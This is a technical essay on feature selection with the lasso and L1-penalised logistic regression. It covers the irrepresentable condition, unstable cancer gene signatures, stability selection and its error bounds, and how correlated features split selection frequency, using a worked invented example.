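In L1-penalised logistic regression, shrinking a coefficient alters the score, and a small change in the score changes the predicted probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the residual left by shrinkage is concentrated in the observations whose outcome is uncertain. The condition keeps its form, but the regression of the noise feature on the relevant ones has to weight each observation by p(1 − p), with p now the true probability.

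The weights can change whether the condition holds. Suppose that answer length is standardised and normally distributed, and that each standard deviation adds 2 to the log-odds of a correct answer. The analyst also includes a cut-off feature, which is +1 if the answer is longer than average and −1 if it is shorter. This feature adds nothing once the exact length is known. An unweighted regression of the cut-off on length gives a coefficient of 0.80, so the ordinary condition holds, as it must with one relevant feature. The weighted regression gives about 1.25, so the logistic version fails and the model selects the cut-off too. The weighted regression emphasises the uncertain answers, which are those of roughly average length. Length is close to zero for these answers while the cut-off is still −1 or +1, so a small coefficient on the cut-off corrects their predictions more than the same coefficient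 on length would. Analysts commonly include both a measurement and a thresholded copy of it, and the example suggests that this is a bad idea when the selected set will be interpreted.

*Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (2009) proves that the weighted condition is sufficient when it holds with a margin. It also states without proof that a weak form, which allows the sum to equal 1, is necessary. *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression* (Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty, 2010) uses a slightly stricter version, which must hold for every combination of signs, to study networks of yes/no features, such as politicians' votes on bills. The method fits an L1-penalised logistic regression of each feature on all the others and treats the selected features as its neighbours in the network. Given the condition, enough data and a large enough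 λ, the method leaves out every false neighbour and finds every true one whose effect is not too small.

The constants in the theorem are impractical. With a margin of 0.5 and 100 features, the smallest λ it allows is 48√(log 100/n), where n is the number of observations. In the theorem's set-up, any λ above 1 removes every feature from the model, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee below about 10,600 observations. It is more useful as a description of how the sample must grow with the size of the network. Researchers still rely on conditions of this kind. *Fast high-dimensional mean testing via logistic regression* (2026) assumes one because methods that avoid it, such as the adaptive lasso, generally need two stages of fitting and more computation.

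### Why predictions stay good

None of this harms prediction much. Replacing L with S raises the log-loss from 0.562 to 0.568. A noise feature that enters because it is correlated with relevant features carries information about them, so including it can slightly improve prediction when the size of the coefficients is limited. In the example with ρ = 0.6, suppose we cap the sum of the absolute coefficients at 1.2. Without feature 3, the best coefficients are 0.6 on each relevant feature, which adds 0.32 to the mean squared error of the true model. With feature 3, the best coefficients are 0.47 on each relevant feature and 0.27 on the noise feature, which adds 0.30.

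The theory treats prediction and feature selection separately. The second theorem in *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* bounds how far the log-loss can exceed that of the true model. The bound shrinks as the sample grows and doesn't require the irrepresentable condition. It does require a different condition that rules out some kinds of extreme collinearity, but good predictions are possible without it. For example, exact duplicates violate this condition, yet swapping one for the other changes no predictions. A low log-loss on new data is therefore evidence that the selected features together carry the relevant information, but very weak evidence that they are the right ones.

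There may be no correct set of features to find. Bratsberg and colleagues consider data in which a few unobserved quantities, such as the activity of biological pathways, drive both the outcome and thousands of measured features. Each measured feature is then a proxy for something unobserved, and the best linear predictor spreads small coefficients over a great many of them. Although the lasso selects only a few, Bratsberg and colleagues prove that its prediction error has a favourable bound, which improves as the number of features grows.

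They also rerun a small example with two unobserved quantities and three noisy measurements of each. The lasso predicted new observations better than the elastic net, which adds an L2 term to the penalty, but its coefficients were further from those of the best linear predictor. I find this the most convincing explanation of why sparse models predict so well in fields where nobody believes that only a few features matter.

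### Gene signatures that barely overlapped

A well-known real example comes from cancer research. In the early 2000s several groups used microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tumour sample, to find short lists of genes that predict patients' outcomes. These lists, called signatures, predicted survival with some success, but different groups' lists for breast cancer had almost no genes in common. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, showed that such disagreement can arise even within one data set analysed with one method. They obtained many different lists that predicted equally well, depending on which patients they used to select the genes.

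Ein-Dor and colleagues traced this instability to three properties of the data. Many genes are correlated with survival, the differences between those correlations are small, and the correlations fluctuate strongly from one subset of patients to another. L and S have the same problem on a small scale. Ein-Dor and colleagues ranked genes by their individual correlations with survival and did not use an L1 penalty, so the lasso is not the only method that produces unstable lists. Zucknick, Stronach and colleagues studied the same question for penalised logistic regression in *On the stability of gene expression profiles derived via sparse penalised likelihood*, and expected collinearity to produce many equally good sets there too.

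Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, reanalysed published studies by repeatedly drawing new training sets of patients. The gene lists varied greatly with the patients drawn, and several of the published classifiers did no better than chance. In a later review, *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer*, they called the lists "highly unstable" and judged that the published combinations had some prognostic value, but that it seemed to have been oversold.

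Later work largely explained how gene lists with so little in common could predict about equally well. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* found 524 genes individually associated with survival, and the expression of 71% of them rose and fell closely with that of genes involved in cell proliferation. Many of the selected genes are therefore probably proxies for proliferation. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* compared two signatures that shared only two genes and found 142 groups of functionally related genes that were over-represented in both.

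Gene lists chosen at random also predict survival, as expected if so many genes are proxies for the same thing. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* compared each of 47 published signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Only 18 of the 47 were more strongly associated with outcome than 95% of the random sets, and 11 were weaker than the median random set. A signature's success at prediction is therefore poor evidence that its particular genes drive the disease.

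*Pooling breast cancer datasets has a synergetic effect on classification performance* reports that signatures became more stable when datasets were combined into a larger sample. However, He and Yu (2018), in *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery*, cite a calculation by Ein-Dor and others that a stable list would need at least thousands of samples, when a typical study had hundreds.

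In *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011) compared feature selection methods on public breast cancer data. Complex methods generally did no better than testing genes one at a time, and combining the selections from many resampled data sets generally did not improve the results.

A method can also easily be stable for the wrong reasons, such as ignoring the outcome. In *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology*, a 2026 analysis of breast cancer data, the method with perfectly consistent rankings selected the genes whose activity varied most between tumours, without using the survival data.

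## How stability selection ranks features, and what its error bound promises

Ein-Dor and colleagues showed how unstable gene lists were by repeating the selection on different subsets of the same patients. Stability selection makes this repetition part of the method. It refits the model on many random halves of the data and keeps the features selected in most of the fits. Torsten Hothorn, a statistician whose comments were published with Meinshausen and Bühlmann's paper, traced the idea to a 1992 article on survival models. Meinshausen and Bühlmann added a bound on the number of noise features selected.

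### The algorithm

With L1-penalised logistic regression, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
2. Fit the regularisation path on that half, down to some smallest λ.
3. Record the selected set at each λ.
4. Repeat with new random halves, about 100 times in all.
5. For each feature and each λ, compute the selection frequency, the share of the halves in which the feature has a non-zero coefficient.
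6. Take each feature's highest selection frequency over the range of λ, and keep the feature if this reaches the threshold, usually somewhere from 0.6 to 0.9.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann used halves of the data because they behave much like bootstrap samples (full-size samples drawn with replacement) and take less time to fit. When features outnumber observations, the time needed to compute a lasso path grows with the square of the number of observations, so fitting 100 halves takes as long as 25 fits on the full data, or about three times as long as tenfold cross-validation.

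The analyst has to decide where to stop each regularisation path. The simplest rule is to stop once a fixed number of features, q, has entered the model. The manual page for the R package stabs, *stabsel function*, warns against fixing λ instead.

We can apply stability selection to the 400 invented answers, using L, C and the 1,000 random features but not S. In a half of 200 answers, a noise feature's average product with the residual has a standard deviation of about 0.028, compared with 0.02 in the full data. Stopping each path at 28 features then means a λ of about 0.063, which lets in some 26 noise features along with L and C, but most of those noise features differ from one half to the next. To reach a selection frequency of 0.9, a noise feature needs an average product of about 0.09 over all 400 answers, which is 4.4 standard deviations from zero. By this rough calculation, the expected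 number of noise features that pass is 0.01. L and C are in practically every selected set.

A single fit on all 400 answers with λ at about 0.09 would give nearly the same result. So when features are uncorrelated, stability selection is mostly a roundabout way of choosing a larger λ. Rothman, Levina and Zhu, who also commented on the paper, saw the same effect in a simulated network of 30 weakly correlated features. Stability selection is still useful because the analyst doesn't have to work out how large λ should be.

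Selection frequency is also a poor measure of strength. In the example, L and C both have frequencies near 1, although L is clearly the better feature. Bodinier, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Stability Selection and Consensus Clustering in R*, suggest reading the frequency as a feature's importance given the other important features, but this works only for features weak enough to be missed some of the time. A frequency of 0.9 also does not mean a 90% chance that the feature is relevant.

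Bach independently developed a close relative of stability selection, the bolasso (2008), at about the same time. It fits the lasso to bootstrap samples and keeps only the features selected in every sample, which amounts to a threshold of 1. It then fits a final lasso to those features. Bach proved that the method finds the right features as the sample grows, provided the number of features stays fixed and λ shrinks at a particular rate. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that a larger λ can let noise features in.

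### The stability path on the riboflavin data

A stability path is like a regularisation path, but it traces each feature's selection frequency instead of its coefficient. Meinshausen and Bühlmann compared the two on 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict how fast the bacteria produced riboflavin (vitamin B2). Because the outcome is continuous, they used the lasso rather than L1-penalised logistic regression.

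Meinshausen and Bühlmann shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any relation between the shuffled genes and riboflavin production. They used the same shuffle for every gene, so the shuffled genes kept their correlations with one another. They chose the other six at random from the 200 genes most strongly associated with riboflavin production.

On the regularisation path, three of the six genes stand out and the other three are hard to distinguish from the shuffled genes. Any λ small enough to select all six also selects many shuffled genes, and the model chosen by cross-validation contained 14 of them. On the stability path, at least four of the six stand out clearly.

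A good method would not necessarily find all six genes. Ahmed and Richardson reanalysed the data for the published discussion and fitted an ordinary regression to the six unshuffled genes alone. Only one gene had a p-value below 0.05, and three had p-values below 0.10. But testing all 4,088 genes one at a time picked out five of the six. The six were chosen for their individual associations with the outcome, so some may add nothing once the others are known. Ahmed and Richardson found it puzzling that stability selection behaved more like the one-at-a-time tests than like a regression.

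### The error bound

Let p be the number of features, and let q be the average number that a path on half of the data selects anywhere in the range of λ. For any threshold above 0.5, Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that

expected number of noise features kept ≤ q² / ( p × (2 × threshold − 1) )

With 1,000 features, a threshold of 0.9 and a q of about 28, the bound is 28² / (1,000 × 0.8), or about 1. The analyst can also choose the bound first and solve for q. For a bound of 1 with a threshold of 0.6, the paths have to stop at 14 features. A bound of 0.05 also caps the chance of keeping any noise feature at 5%, and with a threshold of 0.9 it requires a q of about 6.

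The bound limits the expected number of noise features selected, not their share of the selected features. A bound of 1 is reassuring if the procedure selects 30 features, but if it selects three, one of them may well be noise.

The proof is short and shows where the bound is loose. Under assumptions discussed below, the chance that the lasso selects a given noise feature on a random half of the data is at most q/p, or 2.8% in the example. Two halves that share no observations are independent, so the chance that the lasso selects the feature on both is at most (q/p)², about 0.0008.

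If a feature has a selection frequency of 0.9, 10% of the halves do not select it. Across all possible splits, the first half therefore misses the feature in 10% of them and the second half misses it in 10%, so both halves select it in at least 80%. In general, the share of splits in which both halves select a feature is at least 2 × frequency − 1.

A noise feature can therefore reach the threshold of 0.9 only if this share is at least 0.8, but the share averages at most 0.0008 over repeated samples. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average a reaches a level b with probability at most a/b. So each noise feature reaches the threshold with probability at most 0.0008/0.8 = 0.001, and the expected number that reach it among 1,000 noise features is at most 1.

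Markov's inequality is exact only for a quantity that always equals either zero or b. Real frequencies are spread much more smoothly, so the bound is usually far too high. In the invented data, the rough estimate of 0.01 is one hundredth of the bound.

### When the assumptions fail

The figure of q/p relies on two assumptions. The first is that the noise features are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change the probability of any pattern of selections, so each is equally likely to be selected. The second is that the lasso does no worse than random guessing, meaning that relevant features make up at least as large a share of the selected features as of all the features.

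Exchangeability is a strong assumption. Cun-Hui Zhang, another of the discussants, worked out that it usually requires all noise features to have the same correlation with any given relevant feature, and all pairs of noise features to have the same correlation. Real data sets rarely meet these conditions. Zhang also sketched a case in which the lasso could do worse than guessing. If the noise features are mixtures of the relevant ones, with weights whose signs match the true coefficients, a short path may fill up with noise features first.

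The bound can fail badly, as it does in the simulation with 200 features from the previous section. Features 1 and 2 are relevant, and feature 3, which is noise, has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Suppose each path stops after five features and the threshold is 0.9. The bound on the expected number of noise features kept is then 25 / (200 × 0.8), or about 0.16. But feature 3 is among the first five to enter on nearly every half, so stability selection almost always keeps it, and the true expected number is at least about 1. Refitting on more halves doesn't help, because the lasso selects feature 3 on nearly all of them.

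### How it did in tests

Meinshausen and Bühlmann compared stability selection with a single fit in 64 simulated settings, running each 100 times. They used two real and five artificial sets of features, and generated the outcomes from between 4 and 50 of the features, so they knew which ones were relevant. The simulations covered linear regression and L1-penalised logistic regression. For logistic regression, they scaled the coefficients so that the best possible classifier would be wrong 1 time in 8 or 1 time in 3.

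The test measured how often each method found 10% or 40% of the relevant features without selecting any noise features. The single fit had an unfair advantage, since it counted as a success if any λ on the path worked. Stability selection still did at least as well, and often much better. Stability selection made little difference when the features were independent, as the invented example suggests. In linear regressions with 50 relevant features, it sometimes selected more noise features than the lasso before finding 80% of the relevant ones, but by that point all the methods had selected many noise features, often hundreds.

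They also checked the bound on the two real feature sets, with between 1 and 12 relevant features. The noise features in these sets are surely not exchangeable. Stability selection kept far fewer noise features than cross-validation and found nearly as many relevant ones, and the number of noise features stayed close to the intended limit. They give that limit as 2.5, although the q and threshold they report give 4. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one combination of q and threshold, and John Shawe-Taylor and Shiliang Sun said in the discussion that they would have liked to see others.

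The discussants' checks were less favourable. Sylvia Richardson applied the bound to the riboflavin data. At a threshold of 0.9 and a q of 57, which gives a bound of 1, only one gene passed. At a threshold of 0.6, three genes passed with a q of 3.9 and a bound of 0.02, but extending the range of λ until a fourth gene passed raised the bound to 3.7. The fourth gene is easy to see on the stability path, but the bound does not help justify selecting it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann replied that the competing methods also supported about three genes.

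Richardson also simulated two data sets with strongly correlated features, each with 120 observations. Stability selection found most of the relevant features only when it also selected many noise features, and two Bayesian search methods did better.

Hui Zou tested how many relevant features stability selection misses. He combined it with a simpler rule, which ranks features by their individual correlation with the outcome, and set the error bound at 1. With 200 observations and 4,000 features, 10 of them relevant, the simple rule on the full data selected 9.5 relevant features on average, along with about 18 noise features. Adding stability selection reduced the average number of noise features to below 0.1 at both thresholds tested, but left only 5.9 relevant features with a threshold of 0.6 and 3.2 with a threshold of 0.9. Raising the threshold nearly halved the number of relevant features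 found, although Meinshausen and Bühlmann describe its influence as very small.

The bound can also be useless when there are few features. Tso-Jung Yen and Yu-Min Yen tried it on a diabetes data set with 442 patients and only 10 features. With the range of λ they first chose, q was 4.57. To expect at most two noise features, they would have needed a threshold of 1.022, but no frequency can exceed 1. The calculation needs q to be small compared with the square root of p, which is only about 3.2 here. Also, if the smallest λ is close to zero, nearly every feature gets a frequency near 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann advise fixing q in advance.

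### What a shorter list costs in prediction

Shawe-Taylor and Sun studied whether stability selection improves predictions. They predicted cholesterol in 1,842 people from 787 genetic features and six risk factors, such as age and body mass index. They trained on 1,200 people, tested on the other 642, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

| Method | Features kept, on average | Prediction error on new people |
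|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, all features | 792 | 0.752 |
| Lasso | 109 | 0.707 |
| Stability selection with threshold 0.2, then lasso | 117 | 0.716 |
| Stability selection with threshold 0.35, then lasso | 45 | 0.715 |
| Stability selection with threshold 0.5, then lasso | 11 | 0.713 |

The root-mean-square error varied by about 0.017 from one split of the data to another, so the differences between the lasso and stability selection are small. The predictions did not improve, but a list of 11 features did almost as well as a list of 109, and the shorter list is worth the slightly larger error for anyone who wants to read the model.

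None of these thresholds is above 0.5, so the error bound does not apply to any of the lists. In the experiment, a few features were enough for prediction, but we learn little about whether they were the right ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann said in their reply that stability selection might not be appropriate for someone unwilling to give up any accuracy.

### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2013), in *Variable selection with error control*, changed how the halves are drawn and, more importantly, which quantity the bound limits. They draw a random half of the data, then fit the model to both that half and the other half. They recommend 50 such complementary pairs, or 100 fits, about as many as before.

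Their bound doesn't mention noise features. Consider the share of new samples, each half the size of the data set, on which the lasso would select a given feature. This is the feature's long-run selection frequency, and the frequency in the subsamples estimates it. Call a feature "low-frequency" if its long-run frequency is at most some value θ. Then

expected number of low-frequency features kept ≤ θ / (2 × threshold − 1) × expected number of low-frequency features selected on one half

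A natural choice for θ is q/p, the average selection probability across all features. With 1,000 features, a q of 50 and a threshold of 0.6, the multiplier is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, so on average stability selection keeps at most a quarter as many below-average features as a single fit on half of the data.

The proof follows the earlier one but skips the step that needed assumptions. A feature with long-run frequency f has a chance of exactly f² of being selected on both halves of a pair. For a low-frequency feature, f ≤ θ, so f² is at most θf. The bound therefore doesn't require the noise features to be exchangeable or the lasso to beat random guessing, and it holds even with one pair. If both original assumptions hold, it reduces to Meinshausen and Bühlmann's formula.

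The analyst loses any guarantee about noise features. Feature 3 in the simulation has a long-run selection frequency close to 1, so it is not a low-frequency feature, and keeping it does not count as an error. Shah and Samworth defend this by arguing that stability selection can only build on the method it repeats, so the most one can hope for is that it keeps the features the lasso usually selects and drops those it rarely selects. This is a fair description, and probably the best way to think about stability selection in general.

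Shah and Samworth also tighten the bound by replacing Markov's inequality. They assume that the share of pairs in which both halves select a low-frequency feature has a distribution with a single peak. Their simulations support this. With 50 pairs, the single-peak assumption lets the analyst stop the paths much later. This is the largest q that gives a bound of 1 with 1,000 features:

| Threshold | Original bound | Single-peak bound |
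|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 48 |

A stronger assumption about the shape of the distribution, which they call r-concavity, tightens the bound further, but the bound then has to be computed numerically. They chose the details of this assumption to fit their simulations, so it rests on empirical evidence and not on a theorem. The bound failed in only one of several hundred settings, which included logistic regressions. In that setting, selection kept an average of 1.034 low-frequency features against a limit of 1.

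In almost all settings, stability selection with thresholds from this tightest bound found over 75% of the relevant features it could have found with the ideal threshold. It did worse when neighbouring features had correlations of 0.75 or more. A single lasso fit with the ideal λ did about as well as stability selection with the ideal threshold, but nobody knows the ideal λ in practice, and the bound gives a reasonable way to set the threshold without it.

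Shah and Samworth used L1-penalised logistic regression to distinguish 40 colon tumours from 22 samples of normal tissue by the activity of 1,908 genes. They gave every half of the data the same proportion of tumours, because a half with only one kind of tissue would be useless. This is a sensible precaution whenever one outcome is rare. With q at 8 and a limit of 0.5 low-frequency genes, the original bound kept an average of 1.1 genes and gave a classification error of 21.7%, while the r-concave bound kept 5.1 genes and gave an error of 15.8%. The original bound was so strict here that it excluded useful genes. Always guessing "tumour" would have been wrong about a third of the time.

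The stabs package implements both the original bound and the tighter ones. The user sets two of three values (the threshold, q and the limit on false selections), and the package calculates the third. By default it uses 50 complementary pairs and the single-peak assumption. Its manual page, *stabsel function*, describes the limit as one on false positives, which is a stronger claim than Shah and Samworth proved for complementary pairs.

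All of these bounds also assume that the observations are independent. If a data set has several measurements from each patient, the analyst should subsample patients rather than individual measurements, since otherwise the two halves of a pair would contain measurements from the same patients.

### Choosing λ and the threshold from the data

The bound relates q, the threshold and the error limit, but the analyst still has to choose two of them. Several newer methods are designed to remove this choice.

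Bodinier, Filippi and colleagues (2023), in *Automated calibration for stability selection in penalised regression and graphical models*, choose λ and the threshold together by maximising a stability score. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, they sort features into those with a selection frequency of at least 0.9, those with a frequency of at most 0.1, and those in between. They then calculate the probability of this sorting if every feature had the same chance of selection on each half. The score is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is higher when the sorting is less likely to arise by chance. The analyst can also exclude settings whose error bound is too high.

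In a simulated linear regression with 50 features, this method chose a threshold of 0.86 and kept 8 of the 10 relevant features and one noise feature. Bodinier and colleagues also ran it with L1-penalised logistic regression on 251 women, about half of whom later developed lung cancer. From 159 chemical marks on DNA that are associated with smoking, it kept 21 at a threshold of 0.66. A model with these 21 marks ranked a woman who later developed cancer above one who did not 69% of the time. A simple measure of how much each woman had smoked did so 74% of the time.

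The score is higher when the lasso's selections are more consistent, but those selections can be consistently wrong, as they are for feature 3. Bodinier and colleagues also warn that the most stable features need not be the most predictive. They recommend adding the features to an unpenalised model one at a time, in order of selection frequency, and checking where the predictions stop improving. This check takes little computation.

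The group's R package, sharp, now uses a simpler score. It compares the average selection frequency of the kept features with that of the dropped features, using the z statistic for a difference between two proportions. Bodinier and colleagues search thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99, so the package can select a threshold of 0.5 or lower, where the error bounds above no longer apply.

Stabl instead adds artificial noise features to the data. The analyst knows that these are irrelevant, so how often they are selected helps show where to set the threshold. In *Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl*, Hédou, Marić and colleagues tested it on synthetic data and five clinical studies. It reduced data sets of 1,400 to 35,000 features to between 4 and 34 candidates, and predicted about as well as the usual sparse methods. It is likely to be weaker when noise features are correlated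 with relevant ones, because artificial features without that correlation are a poor guide to how often a noise feature like feature 3 is selected.

The most direct improvement to the bound changes the step that takes each feature's highest selection frequency over the range of λ. Richardson asked in 2010 whether some form of averaging over λ would be better. Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, do essentially that by integrating each stability path over λ. They report bounds on the expected number of false positives that are orders of magnitude stronger than earlier ones, for the same amount of computation. The analyst sets one number, either the expected number of false positives or the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the features kept). In simulations and in data on prostate and colon cancer, the method found considerably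 more features for the same target. Few genes were selected under the original bound on the riboflavin and colon data, so this seems the most useful of the newer methods for an analyst who wants an error guarantee.

### Measuring agreement between selected sets

Stability selection assesses features one at a time. A single number for how much the selected sets agree is also useful, for instance to compare two values of λ or two methods. Simple measures of overlap depend on the size of the sets. Two random sets of 500 features out of 1,000 share about 250, which is a third of the features that appear in at least one of them. For two random sets of 10, the shared fraction is about half a percent.

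Sarah Nogueira and colleagues proposed an index in 2018 that corrects for this. Suppose that M subsamples select k of the p features on average, and let f be the selection frequency of a feature. The index is

1 − [ average of f(1 − f) over all features × M/(M − 1) ] / [ (k/p)(1 − k/p) ]

The quantity f(1 − f) is zero for a feature that is always or never selected and largest for one selected half the time. The denominator is the average value the numerator would have if every feature were equally likely to be selected. The index is therefore 1 when all selected sets are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than random sets would.

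Suppose the model selects 10 of 1,000 features on each of 100 subsamples. If eight of the selected features are the same every time and the other two are random, the index is 0.80. If all ten are random, it is about 0.

Two random halves of the same data share half their observations on average, so their selected sets agree more than those of two separate studies of that size would. Complementary halves share none, so they give a fairer comparison. The index also counts a switch from L to S as a disagreement, although the two features carry almost the same information.

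## Why correlated features split the vote

When a model switches between L and S from one half of the data to the next, both features lose selection frequency. This is usually called vote splitting, a name that goes back to Shah and Samworth (2013). In *Discussion of ‘Correlated variables in regression’*, they warned that two or more highly correlated relevant features can "split the vote", so that stability selection keeps none of them. A weaker feature with no near-copy can pass the threshold while the stronger ones miss it.

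### Counting halves of the 400 answers

Let λ = 0.19 and let each half contain 200 answers. To keep the counting simple, suppose every half contains 193 of the 386 answers where L and S agree and 7 of the 14 where they disagree. Correctness matches both features in 146 of the 193. C matches correctness in 140 of the 200 answers and is uncorrelated with L and S, as before. The halves then differ only in which 7 of those 14 answers they contain.

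In each disputed answer, correctness matches either L or S, so one of the two has a majority of the 7. Suppose L leads by 4 to 3. It then matches correctness in 150 of the 200 answers and S in 149, and S stays out of the model until λ falls to 0.179, as in the full data. If L leads by more, S enters at a lower λ. The same holds with L and S swapped. At λ = 0.19 the model therefore selects exactly one of the two on every half, along with C, which enters at 0.20.

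There are 3,432 ways to choose 7 answers from 14. Correctness matches L in 8 of the 14 and S in 6, so L has the majority in

- 1,400 draws with 4 matches for L and 3 for S (70 × 20),
- 840 draws with 5 and 2 (56 × 15),
- 168 draws with 6 and 1 (28 × 6),
- 8 draws with 7 and 0.

That makes 2,416 draws, or 70%.

| Feature | Log-loss with this feature alone | Selection frequency at λ = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
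| L | 0.562 | 70% |
| S | 0.568 | 30% |
| C | 0.611 | 100% |
| L or S | | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.8, stability selection keeps only C, the weakest of the three features. A single fit to all 400 answers at the same λ selects L and C. After refitting without a penalty, the log-loss is 0.443 for L and C, and 0.611 for C alone. With a threshold of 0.6, stability selection keeps L and C and rejects S, although S agrees with correctness on only two fewer answers than L.

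These halves are idealised. With random halves, the model would still switch between L and S, but the results would be less tidy. A random half would usually have between 3 and 11 disputed answers. C's average product with the residual would vary between halves with a standard deviation of about 0.023, so at λ = 0.19 the model would leave out C on about a third of them.

### The same data can favour either feature or neither

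All the halves come from the same 400 answers, so chance patterns in those answers affect the frequencies. Suppose L and S were truly equally good, and each disputed answer were a coin toss between them. The next table gives the possible splits of the 14 disputed answers, the chance of each split, and the resulting frequencies at λ = 0.19, with the other counts unchanged.

| Split of the 14 disputed answers | Selection frequencies of the two features | Chance of this split |
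|---|---|---|
| 7–7 | 50% and 50% | 21% |
| 8–6 | 70% and 30% | 37% |
| 9–5 | 87% and 13% | 24% |
| 10–4 | 97% and 3% | 12% |
| 11–3 or wider | 100% and 0% | 6% |

With a threshold of 0.8, stability selection would reject both features in 58% of samples. In the other 42% it would keep one, chosen by chance. A 10–4 split would give one feature a frequency of 97%, which would look like solid evidence for it over the other even though the two are equivalent.

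Paul Kirk, Alexandra Lewin and Michael Stumpf reported this pattern in 2010, in the discussion published with Meinshausen and Bühlmann's paper. They simulated linear regressions with 50 observations and 500 features, of which the first eight were relevant, each with a coefficient of 1. Features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.8, as did each pair among features 3, 4 and 5. The other features were independent. In some simulated data sets, either feature 1 or feature 2 had a high selection frequency and the other a low one. In others, both had middling frequencies and could miss the threshold. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, the higher the frequency of one feature, the lower that of the other. Each feature had its own effect on the outcome, so missing either one is an error even for an analyst who doesn't care about prediction.

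John Kent raised the same problem in the discussion, without a simulation. If two features have similar explanatory power, a model that includes one doesn't need the other. He expected each to have a selection frequency of about 50%, in which case "you might falsely conclude that neither variable is needed".

Meinshausen and Bühlmann called this a very important point and replied that stability selection puts a large emphasis on avoiding false selections, so it may miss important features that are highly correlated with irrelevant ones. They compared this to the classical significance test for a regression coefficient. The invented data illustrate the comparison. In an ordinary logistic regression, L's coefficient is 9.5 times its standard error when L is the only feature, and S's is 9.3 times its standard error when S is the only feature. With both in the model, the ratios drop to 2.6 for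 L and 1.5 for S, because only the 14 disputed answers can separate the two.

The reply is a fair description, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Kent and Kirk's group were concerned with important features that are correlated with each other, while the reply is about important features correlated with irrelevant ones. Caution is also an odd explanation for rejecting both L and S when the model selects one of them on every half, which is very strong evidence that at least one belongs in the model. Two large standard errors in an ordinary regression are at least a hint of collinearity, but a selection frequency of 50% is not, because a weak feature with no near-copies can have the same frequency.

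### Faletto and Bien's theorem

Part of the problem follows from symmetry alone. Suppose two proxies are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns does not change the distribution of the data. The model then selects each with the same probability. If it almost never selects both on the same half of the data, the two probabilities add up to at most about 1, so neither can be much above ½. With ten such proxies, the limit is about 1/10. This argument applies to L1-penalised logistic regression as much as to the lasso. It is harder to show that the model selects only one proxy, and that it selects a weaker feature before the second proxy.

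Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved this for a small linear model. They say that many earlier papers had noted the lasso's habit of picking one feature from a correlated group, but that nobody had proved it. In their set-up, the outcome is

β × Z + X₃ + noise

where Z and X₃ are independent and both have variance 1. The analyst observes X₃ but not Z. In place of Z there are two proxies, X₁ and X₂, each equal to Z plus a little noise of its own. β is greater than 1, so Z matters more than X₃.

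By the theorem, the first two features on the lasso path in a large enough sample are almost always X₃ and one of the proxies, X₁ or X₂, each chosen with probability close to ½. The corollary applies this to stability selection, where each half of the data contributes the first two features on its path. As the sample grows, the expected selection frequency of X₃ tends to 1, while those of X₁ and X₂ tend to at most ½. Yet either proxy alone would predict the outcome better than X₃ alone. Stability selection therefore ranks the features in the wrong order for prediction, and changing the threshold does not change that order.

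The assumptions are narrow. The model is linear and all quantities are Gaussian. The proxies' noise variance is 10/√(n log n), where n is the number of observations, so their correlation approaches 1 as the sample grows. β must lie in a small range between 1 and 2, and both ends of that range also approach 1.

The last two assumptions are needed so that, if X₁ enters first, X₃ enters before X₂. As λ falls, X₁'s coefficient grows and leaves less for X₂ to explain, while X₃ is unaffected and enters when λ reaches roughly 1. If β were much larger than 1, λ would have a long way to fall before X₃ entered, and X₂ could enter in the meantime.

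The correlation has to approach 1 because vote splitting at a fixed correlation goes away with enough data. With 40,000 answers in the same proportions as the 400, 1,400 would be disputed. L would have the majority in almost every half, and its frequency at λ = 0.19 would be close to 100%. If L and S were equally good, both would enter the model at nearly the same λ, well above 0.19, and both frequencies would be close to 100%. So vote splitting happens when the sample is too small to tell near-copies apart, and closer copies take more data to tell apart.

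The theorem also requires more than 44,000 observations, whatever the noise in the outcome, and the corollary requires that many in each half. At 44,000 observations, the two proxies have a correlation of about 0.986. The theorem's error term includes the factor (log n)^(3/2)/n^(1/4), which is still 1.6 at a million observations, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The result is best read as a statement about the limit of large samples, and it gives no estimate of how badly the votes will split in a study with 200 patients.

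Faletto and Bien prove the limits of ½, ½ and 1 only for L1-penalised linear regression, and there does not seem to be a published equivalent for logistic regression. There is little reason to expect logistic regression to behave differently, because a feature enters either model by the same rule: its average product with the residual must be greater than λ. The 400 answers also show the effect with a yes/no outcome.

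In their work on decorrelating features, Nouraie and colleagues add that this kind of instability is not limited to data sets with more features than observations. Faletto and Bien's set-up has three features and tens of thousands of observations.

### Ten proxies for one cause

Faletto and Bien's simulation is closer to the data sets that people analyse. Each simulated data set has 200 observations and 100 features:

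- ten proxies for an unobserved Z, each with a correlation of 0.9 with Z;
- ten weak features that affect the outcome directly, with coefficients of 1, 0.71, 0.58 and so on down to 0.32;
- 80 noise features.

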